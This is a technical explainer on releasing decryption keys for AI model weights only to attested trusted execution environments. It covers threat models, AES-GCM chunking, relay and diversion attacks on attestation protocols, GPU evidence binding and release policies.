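# Key release conditioned on attestation for protecting AI model weights

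## What does attested key release protect, and against whom?

Attested key release protects an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while the model runs on a server that the model's owner may not control. The owner encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a separate service, the key broker. The broker releases the key only to a server that proves, with a statement signed by its hardware, that it is running approved software, so no other server can read the encrypted file. A server that receives the key decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

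Weights are worth this trouble because they capture nearly everything that goes into training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares a rival who wants to reproduce a leading model with a thief who steals its weights. The rival needs vast computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how, while the thief needs the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND then put the price of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After the theft, the owner can no longer monitor or restrict what anyone does with the stolen copy.

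### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Companies routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, but neither measure protects the weights while they are in use. To answer a request, a server multiplies the numbers in the prompt by the weights, which requires the unencrypted weights in memory. Homomorphic encryption would in principle let a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it was not yet mature enough for inference at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

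On an ordinary server, the unencrypted weights sit in memory that several parties can read: the operating system's administrator, whoever controls the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual machines), and the cloud company, through its management tools. An intruder who gains the same access as any of them can read the weights too.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to block that view. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the rest of the host. The host here means the physical server with its firmware, hypervisor and operators. The hardware also disables debugging functions, such as breakpoints and traces, that would let an outsider watch or alter the program. A virtual machine that runs entirely as a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP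 both support these, and in both the processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Existing software runs in a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the model owner has to trust the operating system and every service inside it.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, commonly graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covers only the central processor leaves the weights exposed on the accelerator, where they are held most of the time. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the policy blogger elsiejang1, reports that NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, which shipped in July 2023. In early 2026 the same writer found no public documentation of on-chip memory encryption for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

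Accounts differ on whether the NVIDIA mode encrypts the GPU's own memory. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, describes the mode as encrypting it, whereas elsiejang1 reports that the H100 protects that memory with access controls and does not encrypt it at run time. elsiejang1's account fits better with RAND's 2024 observation that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attack. The two arrangements may be equally hard to bypass through software alone, but the difference could determine whether an attacker who can probe the memory chips succeeds.

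### Measurement, attestation and the parties involved

Isolation alone gives the model owner little protection, because a dishonest operator could start a genuine TEE and load it with a program that writes the weights to disk. The owner therefore needs to know what program the TEE has loaded before sending the key.

The hardware supplies that knowledge through measurement, which means computing a cryptographic hash of the software or configuration loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short value that changes if even one bit of the input changes. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor's security hardware computes the first measurement before the guest operating system starts. Firmware can then measure the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader can do the same for the operating system kernel. Each stage is measured before it runs because a program that measured itself could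 report a false hash.

In attestation, the TEE sends its measurements to a remote party in a signed statement called evidence. The signing key's certificates chain back to the chip vendor. The measured software image does not need to be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that contains no secrets and runs whatever model it loads, because anyone who obtains the image can reverse-engineer it.

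The usual names for the parties come from the RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) architecture, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three central roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence against rules and expected values, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In attested key release, the TEE is the attester, the key broker is the relying party, and the verifier may be a separate service or part of the key broker. Two other roles supply information to the verifier. An endorser, normally the chip vendor, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. Several suppliers may have to contribute these values for a model's serving stack,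 which includes all the software from firmware to inference program.

*RFC 9334* includes protecting a machine-learning model among its use cases. A manufacturer's service releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already installed on the device, after the device passes attestation. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

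Birkholz and colleagues also separate trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A matching measurement establishes only which software the TEE loaded. The owner decided earlier, when approving that software, to trust it with the weights, and a bug the owner missed is as exploitable inside a TEE as outside one.

### Two keys and thirty chunks

Attested key release usually uses envelope encryption, in which a random data key encrypts the weights and a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The key broker keeps the wrapping key. The wrapped data key is tiny and can be stored in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights. When a server passes attestation, the key broker unwraps the data key and returns it in a form that only the attested TEE can read.

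This means the key broker does not have to handle terabytes of data. It also lets the owner replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes instead of the whole model, though this does not help if the data key itself has leaked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to another advantage of a dedicated key service, which is that it makes access to the weights depend on authorisation under a policy rather than on knowing a key.

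Encrypting the weights takes some care because of their size. A common choice of cipher is AES-GCM, which both hides data and detects changes to it. The specification by Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, limits a single AES-GCM message to 2^39 − 256 bits. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, the sum runs as follows:

- Size of the weights: 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 TB.
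- Largest single message: (2^39 − 256) ÷ 8 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 GB.
- Number of messages: 2,000 ÷ 68.7 ≈ 29.1, so at least 30.

The owner must therefore split the file into 30 or more chunks and encrypt each one separately with its own nonce, a number that may be public but must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits and combines that stream with the data. If two chunks share a key and a nonce, they share the stream, and anyone who combines the two encrypted chunks can cancel it out and learn how the underlying weights differ. Reusing a nonce also weakens the protection against forgery. Within one file, the owner can avoid reuse by numbering the chunks and building each nonce from the chunk's number. But nonces will repeat if the owner encrypts a second model, or a new version of the first, under the old data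 key and starts counting from one again. Using a new data key for each model version prevents this.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list overusing one key among the risks of confidential inference, since weights are large enough to reach a cipher's usage limits sooner than most data. These limits may change. NIST, the US standards institute, announced in March 2024 that it intended to revise the cipher's specification, and has asked for comments on variants suited to very high throughput.

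### Who might try to take the weights

The table lists six adversaries in rough order of power. In the "basic design", a single key broker outside the cloud company's control releases a key to a TEE on commercial hardware.

| Adversary | What the adversary can reach | Does the basic design aim to stop this adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief of stored files | Encrypted weights on a disk or in cloud storage | Yes |
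| Cloud administrator | Storage, network and management tools | Yes |
| Attacker who controls the hypervisor | All software on the host outside the TEE | Yes |
| Insider at the model owner | Possibly the source code, the release policy or the original weights | In part |
| Person with physical access to the server | Memory chips, circuit boards and debug ports | No |
| Chip vendor | Chip design, firmware and the root signing keys | No |

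Encryption alone prevents someone who steals the stored files from reading the weights. However, the thief can keep the encrypted copy and decrypt it later if the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

A TEE is added to protect the weights from administrators and from attackers who control the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker with complete control of every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. Such an attacker can copy the TEE's memory but obtains only encrypted data. The attacker can still shut the service down, because a TEE does not guarantee availability, and may learn something from timing and memory-access patterns, which Asad and colleagues concede that current confidential virtual machines do not fully hide. Protection against administrators also depends on who can edit the release policy (the written conditions for releasing the key). If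 the same cloud account holds the weights and can edit the policy, a stolen administrator password is enough to get the weights decrypted.

Some real designs do not cover the table's third row. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a sketch that accompanied the 2025 paper, describes a key server that checks proof of what software is running before it releases keys. But Anthropic judged the methods for sharing encrypted host memory with accelerators immature, and meanwhile relied on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. Knowing that a system uses attestation is therefore not enough to tell which adversaries it stops.

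How well attested key release protects against insiders depends on the insider's job. An engineer who can log in to the host gains nothing from that access, and Asad and colleagues deliberately class the service's operators as untrusted. But an engineer who can approve new software, change the release policy or copy the original weights doesn't need to attack the TEE. Anthropic therefore plans to have its trusted loader accept only programs signed by a build server that enforces review by several engineers. An insider with the right permissions may in practice be more dangerous than an outsider who physically tampers with the hardware, even though the outsider is lower in the table.

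Most commercial products openly assume that whoever houses the machine will not probe its memory bus or swap its memory modules. Asad and colleagues assume this too, but researchers demonstrated physical attacks of this kind on current TEEs in 2024 and 2025. The assumption is odd in a public cloud because, as Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the company that houses the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too. The model owner therefore trusts the company not to tamper with the hardware while distrusting the hypervisor it runs.

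Attested key release depends on trusting the chip vendor and the factory that makes its chips. The vendor certifies the key that signs the attestation evidence, so a dishonest vendor, or a thief with the vendor's root keys, could certify a fake TEE that passes every check. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

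### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security often rank defences by the attacker they can withstand, on a scale that RAND built from interviews with security and AI experts:

- SL1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers.
- SL2: professional but opportunistic attackers who make a moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
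- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Confidential computing, the general name for processing data inside attested TEEs, first appears on the scale at SL4. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right strategic step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also attached three conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the TEE and stored only there. The TEE must run only audited, signed code, fixed in advance, that outputs nothing except the model's response.

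The basic design can meet the last of these conditions if the owner audits the software well. It fails the physical condition on the commercial hardware that RAND examined. The condition about the key is harder to meet because the design depends on a key that comes from outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read this condition as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE. On that reading, a system can perform attested key release as intended and still fall short of SL4.

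For SL5, RAND proposed a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without revealing them. The device would hold the weights themselves, offer inference and limited fine-tuning, and have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no existing example and considered SL5 unattainable at the time.

RAND revised the report in June 2024, mainly to make corrections and add to its list of attacks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework's five levels to research know-how, and the March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues develops SL5 in detail. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can shut out the host without help from the central processor, keep their keys in a dedicated secure element, and resist tampering wherever unencrypted data exists. They say current products fall short because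 NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE in the central processor for memory isolation, and commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks.

### Copies and queries

Attackers can bypass attested key release entirely in two ways. One is to obtain a copy of the weights made before encryption. Training normally happens outside a TEE and leaves unencrypted files on the training servers, and backups may contain more copies. RAND lists less secure copies as a separate attack route. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as they have been encrypted or carrying out both training and encryption inside a TEE. Either measure must be taken before the first key release, and neither helps if a copy has already leaked.

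The other route is the model's normal interface. In an extraction attack, someone sends many queries and tries to work out the weights from the answers. In distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a second model that imitates the first. The TEE stops neither attack, because every query is a valid request and every answer is output the owner approved. Asad and colleagues place repeated querying outside the scope of hardware protection. The owner must rely on other defences, such as limiting the number of queries, detecting suspicious patterns and making small random changes to outputs, which RAND considered less reliable than most of the measures in its report.

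## How does a decryption key reach an attested server?

A confidential virtual machine starts without the key to the weights and has to request it from the key broker. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process in twelve steps, for servers managed by Kubernetes, a system that assigns software to the machines of a cluster. The steps fall into four stages:

- Steps 1 to 4, preparation: The model provider builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the measurements they expect from the guest, the workload and the GPU. The operator then prepares the cluster.
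- Steps 5 and 6, launch: Kubernetes picks a suitable machine. Kata, a program that runs containers inside virtual machines, starts the workload in a measured confidential virtual machine.
- Steps 7 to 10, release: A program inside the virtual machine requests the key. Another program there obtains a nonce and produces evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software. The broker checks the evidence and sends the key.
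- Steps 11 and 12, use: The workload reads the model inside protected memory, and the inference service starts accepting requests.

The broker in this flow is part of Trustee, open-source software from the Confidential Containers project. NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists three parts of Trustee: a Key Broker Service (KBS) that communicates with the server, an Attestation Service that checks evidence, and a store of expected values. By default, Trustee rejects any request without valid evidence.

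### One release, message by message

The cryptography is in steps 7 to 10. The exchange below follows *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification for Trustee's broker, except that the server sends the wrapped data key along with its evidence and the broker unwraps it. This change comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. W stands for the weights, D for the data key, K for the wrapping key, n for the nonce, m for the measurements and AK for the attestation key. H is a hash function, and pk and sk are the public and private halves of a new key pair.

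1. Storage → TEE: Enc(D, W) and Enc(K, D)
2. TEE → broker: a request that names the type of TEE
3. Broker → TEE: n
4. Inside the TEE: generate pk and sk, then compute h = H(n, pk)
5. TEE → broker: n, pk, Enc(K, D), Sign(AK, (m, h)) and the certificates for AK
6. Inside the broker: check the certificates, the signature and m, and check that h = H(n, pk)
7. Broker → TEE: Seal(pk, D)
8. Inside the TEE: use sk to recover D, then D to recover W

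The storage in message 1 can be untrusted because both files are encrypted and AES-GCM detects any altered chunk of the weights. An attacker can still delete the files, or replace them with an older version of the model and its matching wrapped key. The replacement works unless the broker refuses to unwrap keys for retired versions.

The nonce n stops an attacker from recording evidence and sending it again later, perhaps after someone has found a vulnerability in the software it describes. Old evidence also contains an old public key, so replaying it would reveal the data key only to someone with the matching private key. Nonces usually expire quickly. Intel warns in its verifier's documentation that a nonce may expire before a slow request finishes, and recommends that client software be ready to retry.

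The signed measurements m identify the software, and h ties that software to one nonce and one public key. Intel TDX leaves 64 bytes of its evidence free for such data, which is enough for a hash. AMD SEV-SNP has a similar field. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the virtual machine fills in this field and the firmware copies it into the signed report without interpreting it. The signature therefore does not prove that sk is inside the TEE. The broker has to infer this from m, which identifies approved software that generates its key pair internally and never exports the private key.

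That inference also depends on unpredictable random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors in which certain instructions could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. An attacker who can guess the random numbers used to generate a key pair can compute sk without entering the TEE.

The certificates let the broker trace AK to the chip vendor, so a key made up by an attacker fails the check. On AMD chips, the firmware derives AK from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version, so a firmware update also changes the signing key. The broker also needs revocation data, because a correctly signed certificate may belong to a key the vendor has withdrawn. For NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier can ask an online service for a certificate's status and include a separate nonce in the request, which prevents an attacker from replaying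 a response from before the revocation.

To protect the reply, the KBS seals D to pk by encrypting D with a fresh symmetric key and then encrypting that key to pk. The connection already uses HTTPS, but according to the specification, HTTPS alone does not give enough confidentiality. The connection can end at a proxy outside the TEE, and whoever runs the proxy would then see D if it were not sealed. HTTPS is used here to let the TEE recognise the real KBS. An impostor would not learn the weights, but could supply a different model together with a key that opens it. To detect this, the TEE needs the KBS's public key, and the specification leaves it to the operator to deliver that key safely.

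A server may need several secrets, and attesting again for each one would be slow. After a successful attestation, the KBS therefore issues a session cookie and a signed token, and the server can present either one with later requests. The KBS still encrypts every reply to the TEE's public key, so someone who steals the token cannot decrypt the replies.

### How a relay obtains the key

Suppose a designer leaves the public key out of the evidence, so that the TEE signs only its measurements and the nonce. An attacker with an ordinary computer can then proceed as follows, using pk_A for a public key of the attacker's own:

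1. Attacker → broker: a request
2. Broker → attacker: n
3. Attacker → honest TEE: n
4. Honest TEE → attacker: Sign(AK, (m, n))
5. Attacker → broker: Sign(AK, (m, n)) and pk_A
6. Broker → attacker: Seal(pk_A, D)

An attacker can get the broker to send the data key to a machine with no TEE even though every check succeeds. The signature comes from a real chip, the nonce is fresh, and the measurements match approved software. The TEE that answers the broker's challenge can be working correctly, and an attacker who controls a host can get one by starting the approved image there.

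Channel binding stops this relay by making the signature cover h = H(n, pk). If the attacker substitutes pk_A, the hash does not match and the broker refuses to release the key. If the attacker forwards the honest pk, the broker encrypts its reply to pk, and only the honest TEE can decrypt it.

The attestation evidence must include the session binding, and the key broker must check it. *Key Release*, a practical guide, grades brokers from K0 to K4. K0 brokers ignore attestation, while K4 brokers check both the software's exact measurements and the session data. A K3 broker checks the measurements but not the session data, so a relay can redirect the decryption key. The guide places Trustee at K3 or K4, depending on how the operator configures it.

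### Attested TLS under formal analysis

Other designs build attestation into TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS, instead of sealing the reply separately. The TEE is usually the TLS server, and the model owner connects as the client, checks the evidence and sends the data key through the connection.

In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client sends g^x and the server sends g^y. Each side keeps its exponent private, and both compute the shared secret g^xy, from which they derive the session's encryption keys. The server then signs the messages exchanged so far with its certificate's private key. This signature identifies the server, but attestation must also show that the same server is the attested TEE.

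Researchers have used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to look for gaps between these two proofs. They found three kinds of failure.

An attacker can replay evidence that the server produced before the handshake began. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, show this attack against Intel's RA-TLS, a protocol that carries evidence inside a TLS certificate. The underlying analysis dates from 2024.

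In a diversion, the client connects to a genuine TEE, but not the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this flaw in RA-TLS and in TLS-a, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposal that adds freshness to the evidence. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with evidence, so the handshake doesn't establish whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the client to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. If one such TEE anywhere is compromised, the attacker can redirect every client to it. An earlier paper, *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025), proposed keeping the ordinary certificate and adding the evidence alongside it.

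The sealed exchange used by Trustee does not by itself prevent diversion, in which the key goes to an attacker's machine. Approved software produces the same measurements in a guarded data centre and on an attacker's premises, and the broker will seal the key to either machine unless the policy also restricts which processors qualify. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats diversion as a threat only where someone can physically attack the destination machine. This holds if no software attack can break the TEE's isolation.

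In a relay attack, an honest TEE supplies the evidence, but the client's data goes to the attacker. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined designs that send the evidence during the handshake. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and all of them failed. These were built from two kinds of client nonce, the server's public key and a value derived from the client's first message.

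Some of these failures are easier to exploit than others. When the evidence contains only the client's nonce, an attacker only needs to forward the nonce, as in the counterexample above. When it also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which the TEE uses to sign the handshake. With that key, the attacker can sign their own handshake and present the honest TEE's evidence alongside it. The private key might leak through a software bug, or someone outside the TEE might have a copy because the operator supplied the key at run time.

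How serious the second kind of flaw is depends on whether such a leak is realistic. *TEE Anchor* counts putting the server's certificate into the evidence as robust, because under its assumptions the key could leak only through a physical attack. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a TLS key can also leak through software, and cites Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the memory of web servers. A system that serves a model for months runs plenty of code that could contain a similar bug, so for protecting weights it seems safer to assume that software can leak the key.

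Several vendors have accepted the findings. Cocos AI, an open-source platform for confidential computing, published an advisory in March 2026, and the flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation, and the main IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors. Privasys, another vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake in September. The September draft by Sardar and colleagues still classed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service as vulnerable. By then, Meta had updated its specification to include the server's public key as well as a nonce.

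### Three repairs

All the proposed fixes tie the evidence to something that exists only in the current session. Weinhold and colleagues hash the handshake messages together with the shared secret g^xy and include the hash in the evidence. Hashing the messages alone would not be enough, because an attacker could read them on the network and forward them to an honest TEE. With the secret included, the TEE can compute the right hash only if it took part in the key exchange.

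*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that attests that the server's half of the key exchange, g^y, originated inside the protected virtual machine. The client withholds its data until this check succeeds. Because g^y is public, attesting it would give no protection if the TEE would attest any value an attacker supplied.

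Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the TLS handshake. The keys that encrypt application data depend on every handshake message up to the server's last one, and evidence sent earlier cannot cover the messages that follow it. In the scheme Sardar presented in 2025, the two sides complete an ordinary TLS handshake. The client then requests evidence, and the TEE ties it to key material from the finished connection. The extra round trip may annoy a chatbot's users, but it should matter little for releasing a weight key, because a server usually needs that key only at startup, when it also has to load terabytes of weights.

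*Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes Cocos AI's different approach, a redesign that binds the evidence to the handshake's secrets. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories, both rated critical. One concerned an implementation flaw in a check for AMD hardware, which could accept evidence with the binding field empty or missing.

The ProVerif models cover TLS handshakes, not Trustee's sealed reply. Like Contrast and Cocos AI, Trustee puts a nonce and a public key into the evidence, but its TEE uses the key pair to decrypt the reply, not to prove its identity to a series of clients. The TEE generates the pair for one attestation and replaces it at the next challenge. An attacker who extracts the private key sk before then can still read the data key, but sk is useful for a much shorter time than a long-lived TLS key.

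Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways to impersonate an attested endpoint. An attacker can copy the private key that the evidence authenticates, or can use a live TEE that satisfies the client's policy and whose data the attacker can read. Binding the evidence to the session makes a copied key useless for later sessions, but it does not stop an attacker who can already read an approved machine's memory, because the decryption key still goes to the machine that the evidence describes.

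### Extending the boundary to the GPU

NVIDIA's flow releases the data key to the TEE on the CPU, but the model runs mainly on the GPU. The owner therefore needs proof that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, as well as a protected path between the two chips.

The proof starts with a circuit on the GPU, the root of trust, which checks the GPU's firmware before the operating system can communicate with the device (Red Hat, 2026). The GPU then signs its own evidence. By default, Trustee sends this evidence to NVIDIA's online attestation service, according to NVIDIA's deployment guide. An owner who runs the broker independently therefore still relies on NVIDIA to judge the GPU unless the owner changes that setting. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result contains an overall verdict, the nonce and separate checks of the reference data for the GPU's driver and its start-up firmware.

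The confidential mode encrypts data that crosses PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and colleagues describe the use of bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory where one side leaves encrypted data for the other to collect. The CPU's TEE decrypts the stored weights with D, encrypts them again for the link and places them in the buffer. The GPU then copies them from the buffer and decrypts them. The host can read the buffer, but the data there is encrypted.

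The broker also has to know that the two pieces of evidence belong together. Otherwise an attacker could combine real evidence from a confidential virtual machine with real evidence from a GPU elsewhere, while the GPU that receives the weights has its protections switched off. *Trustee Design Principles* describes how the guest software first collects evidence from the GPU and any other devices, then puts a hash of it into the CPU's evidence. If E is the GPU's evidence, the bound value becomes:

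h = H(n, pk, E)

Nobody between the server and the broker can remove or replace E without invalidating the CPU's signature. As with the public key, the broker trusts E because the measured guest software collected it. The arrangement fails if an attacker can forge the CPU's evidence. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers did this to pass off GPU evidence from another machine as their own.

A broker could check only the GPU, which Intel's verifier allows, but Intel describes attesting the processor and GPU together as more secure. In the GPU-only option, Intel's client software generates the nonce instead of receiving it from the verifier, so a dishonest client could choose a nonce in advance and present old evidence as new.

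Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are trying to standardise the joint result. The draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) covers Intel-based confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The verifier reports on each component and can add a field showing whether the components are provably bound to one another ("true", "false" or "unknown"). The result can also include the temporary public key that the broker uses to encrypt secrets. Release is all or nothing, so the broker withholds the key if even one GPU is untrusted.

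### Many GPUs and many servers

The two-terabyte model from the earlier calculation is too large for one GPU's memory, so its operator has to divide it among many GPUs. Attestation scales fairly simply within a single virtual machine, because the guest collects evidence from every GPU and hashes all of it into the CPU's evidence. But NVIDIA warns that guests with many GPUs can produce attestation tokens too long for web request headers, and tells operators to switch to a shorter format.

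The links between GPUs are a harder problem. Kostal and colleagues assume that each GPU keeps released secrets inside its own isolated environment and does not share confidential data over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. They also assume that nobody adds a GPU after attestation, because the attestation result covers only the moment when the guest collected the evidence. Large models normally break the assumption about sharing because their GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design.

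Intermediate results are not the weights, but they can reveal them. Take a layer that computes y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and x a list of d numbers. An observer who records the inputs and outputs for d linearly independent values of x can solve for the whole matrix:

W = YX⁻¹

The columns of X are the recorded inputs, and the columns of Y are the matching outputs. Recovery would be harder in practice because real models put other operations between such layers, and an observer of one link may see only part of the data. An unencrypted link between GPUs could still leak weights as well as user data.

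When a model spans several servers, each server has its own processor and TEE, so evidence from one CPU no longer covers the whole system. The broker can attest each server separately and seal the data key to each one. The servers must also authenticate one another before they exchange data. In the design by Asad and colleagues, a service issues certificates only to workloads that have passed attestation, and the workloads use these certificates to encrypt traffic in both directions. This protects traffic that passes through the CPUs' TEEs, but fast networks such as InfiniBand, which often connect accelerators in different servers, need separate protection.

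### Releasing the key to the processor or to the accelerator

In NVIDIA's flow, the broker seals the data key to a program on the CPU. The key and the decrypted weights therefore both pass through the CPU's protected memory, and a flaw in the guest operating system could expose them even if the GPU works perfectly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a design with two TEEs, because the owner has to trust one on the CPU and another on the GPU.

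They also describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can use the key. Either the accelerator generates the key, or the broker releases it after checking evidence the accelerator produced. In the second case, pk and sk would belong to the accelerator, which would decrypt the weights on arrival. Programs on the CPU would only pass along data they could not read, and would not have to run in a TEE. The guest operating system could then no longer leak the weights, but the accelerator's firmware would have to manage keys and decrypt the model file correctly.

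If an accelerator has no confidential mode, or its operator does not use it, the CPU's TEE can take exclusive control of the accelerator, but the weights cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this arrangement is not completely secure, and that the accelerator would still need isolation, memory encryption and a way to disable debugging.

Direct release would suit owners who want to trust as little software as possible, and it comes close to what Thiergart and colleagues want from accelerators for SL5. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not work this way because, as Asad and colleagues explain, attestation is anchored in the central processor.

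## What does the release policy check, and what can it miss?

The release policy determines which machines, running which software, may have the data key. The model owner writes it in advance, listing the values the attestation evidence must contain. Before the key broker consults the policy, it has already established that genuine hardware signed the evidence, that the evidence is fresh, and that only the attested TEE can read the reply.

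In NVIDIA's flow, the broker refuses a request if the firmware, guest software or runtime policy differs from the registered values. It also refuses if a security feature is disabled or the GPU is in an unapproved state. Most of these checks are simple comparisons, so a policy can be short.

### A small policy and three requests

An owner might write the policy below for one model's data key. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters, whereas a real Intel TDX measurement has 96.

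| Rule | Policy | Approved server | Changed software | Old firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software measurement | a41f or 7c90 | a41f | 3d08 | a41f |
| Firmware security version | 8 or higher | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| GPU | Genuine, in confidential mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of request | Up to 31 March 2027 | 12 January 2027 | 12 January 2027 | 12 January 2027 |
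| Broker's decision | | Release the key | Refuse | Refuse |

The broker releases the key only if every rule holds. With m for the measurement and v for the firmware version, the condition is:

m ∈ {a41f, 7c90} and v ≥ 8 and debugging = off and GPU = confidential and date ≤ 31 March 2027

The second server fails the check because its operator has changed the inference program. The program's hash is now different, but the hash doesn't show whether the operator corrected a spelling mistake or added code that uploads the weights, so the broker withholds the key in either case.

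The third server runs exactly the approved software, but that software depends on the firmware to keep the host out of its memory. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD processors that exploits how the chip routes memory traffic during boot. A malicious cloud host can use it to forge attestation reports without physical access or running any code in the victim's virtual machine. When a vendor fixes a firmware flaw, the owner has to raise the minimum version, or unpatched machines will still qualify. AMD derives the attestation key partly from the firmware version, which makes it harder for old firmware to report a newer version number.

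The release policy needs its own rule for debug mode because the attestation evidence lists that setting separately from the software hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor a TEE in debug mode, and that if such a TEE can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside a TEE too.

The expiry date forces the owner to review the policy, because from 1 April the broker would refuse even the approved server. A server that already has the key would keep it unless the system also requires regular renewal.

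Leaving a rule out can be as dangerous as getting it wrong. In the documentation for version 0.2.4 of C8s (August 2026), Asad and colleagues warn that its internal connections accept any attested machine until the operator lists the expected measurements, which they consider acceptable only for demonstrations. The same version could not enforce the GPU rule in the table, because C8s neither collected GPU evidence in the guest nor required it before issuing a certificate. The April paper had described a combined report covering the processor and the GPU. However, the locked guest software in C8s works with a GPU only if the GPU is in confidential mode, so an owner who pins the guest's measurement gets some of the benefit of the GPU rule.

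A policy normally applies to one key. In the design by Asad and colleagues, the broker checks the virtual machine's measurement and firmware version, then the container image, and finally whether that combination may receive this key. Two model providers can therefore share a physical server without either's software qualifying for the other's key.

### Exact hashes or a trusted signature

The owner can tell the broker to accept any program signed with a release key, the private key the owner's build team uses to sign finished software, instead of listing hashes. C8s supports both approaches for container images. With hash pinning, the virtual machine's measured configuration lists the permitted images. With signing, it contains a public key, and an agent inside the virtual machine checks each image's signature before accepting it. In the signing case, the evidence proves whose images the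 machine will accept, but not which image it is running.

| Event | Exact hashes | Trusted signature |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | The owner adds the new hash before deployment | The owner signs the new build and leaves the policy alone |
| Discovery of a flaw in an old build | The owner deletes its hash | The old signature stays valid, so the owner must ban the build or set a minimum version |
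| Theft of the release key | The thief's program has an unlisted hash and fails | The thief's program passes until the owner replaces the public key |

Replacing the public key is disruptive. The key is part of the measured configuration, so a new one changes the measurement of every virtual machine that contains it. The owner also has to sign all the good builds again.

Hash pinning makes routine work slower. A launch measurement covers the starting state of the virtual processors as well as the software, so C8s operators have to list a separate hash for each configuration they run. On AMD hardware, updates to C8s's list of permitted images reach running confidential pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes starts together) within one refresh interval. They do not reach running pods on Intel TDX, where the operator has to rebuild the guest image to admit a new program. Asad and colleagues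 say pinning scales poorly with many short-lived workloads, and they use signing by default on platforms with many customers.

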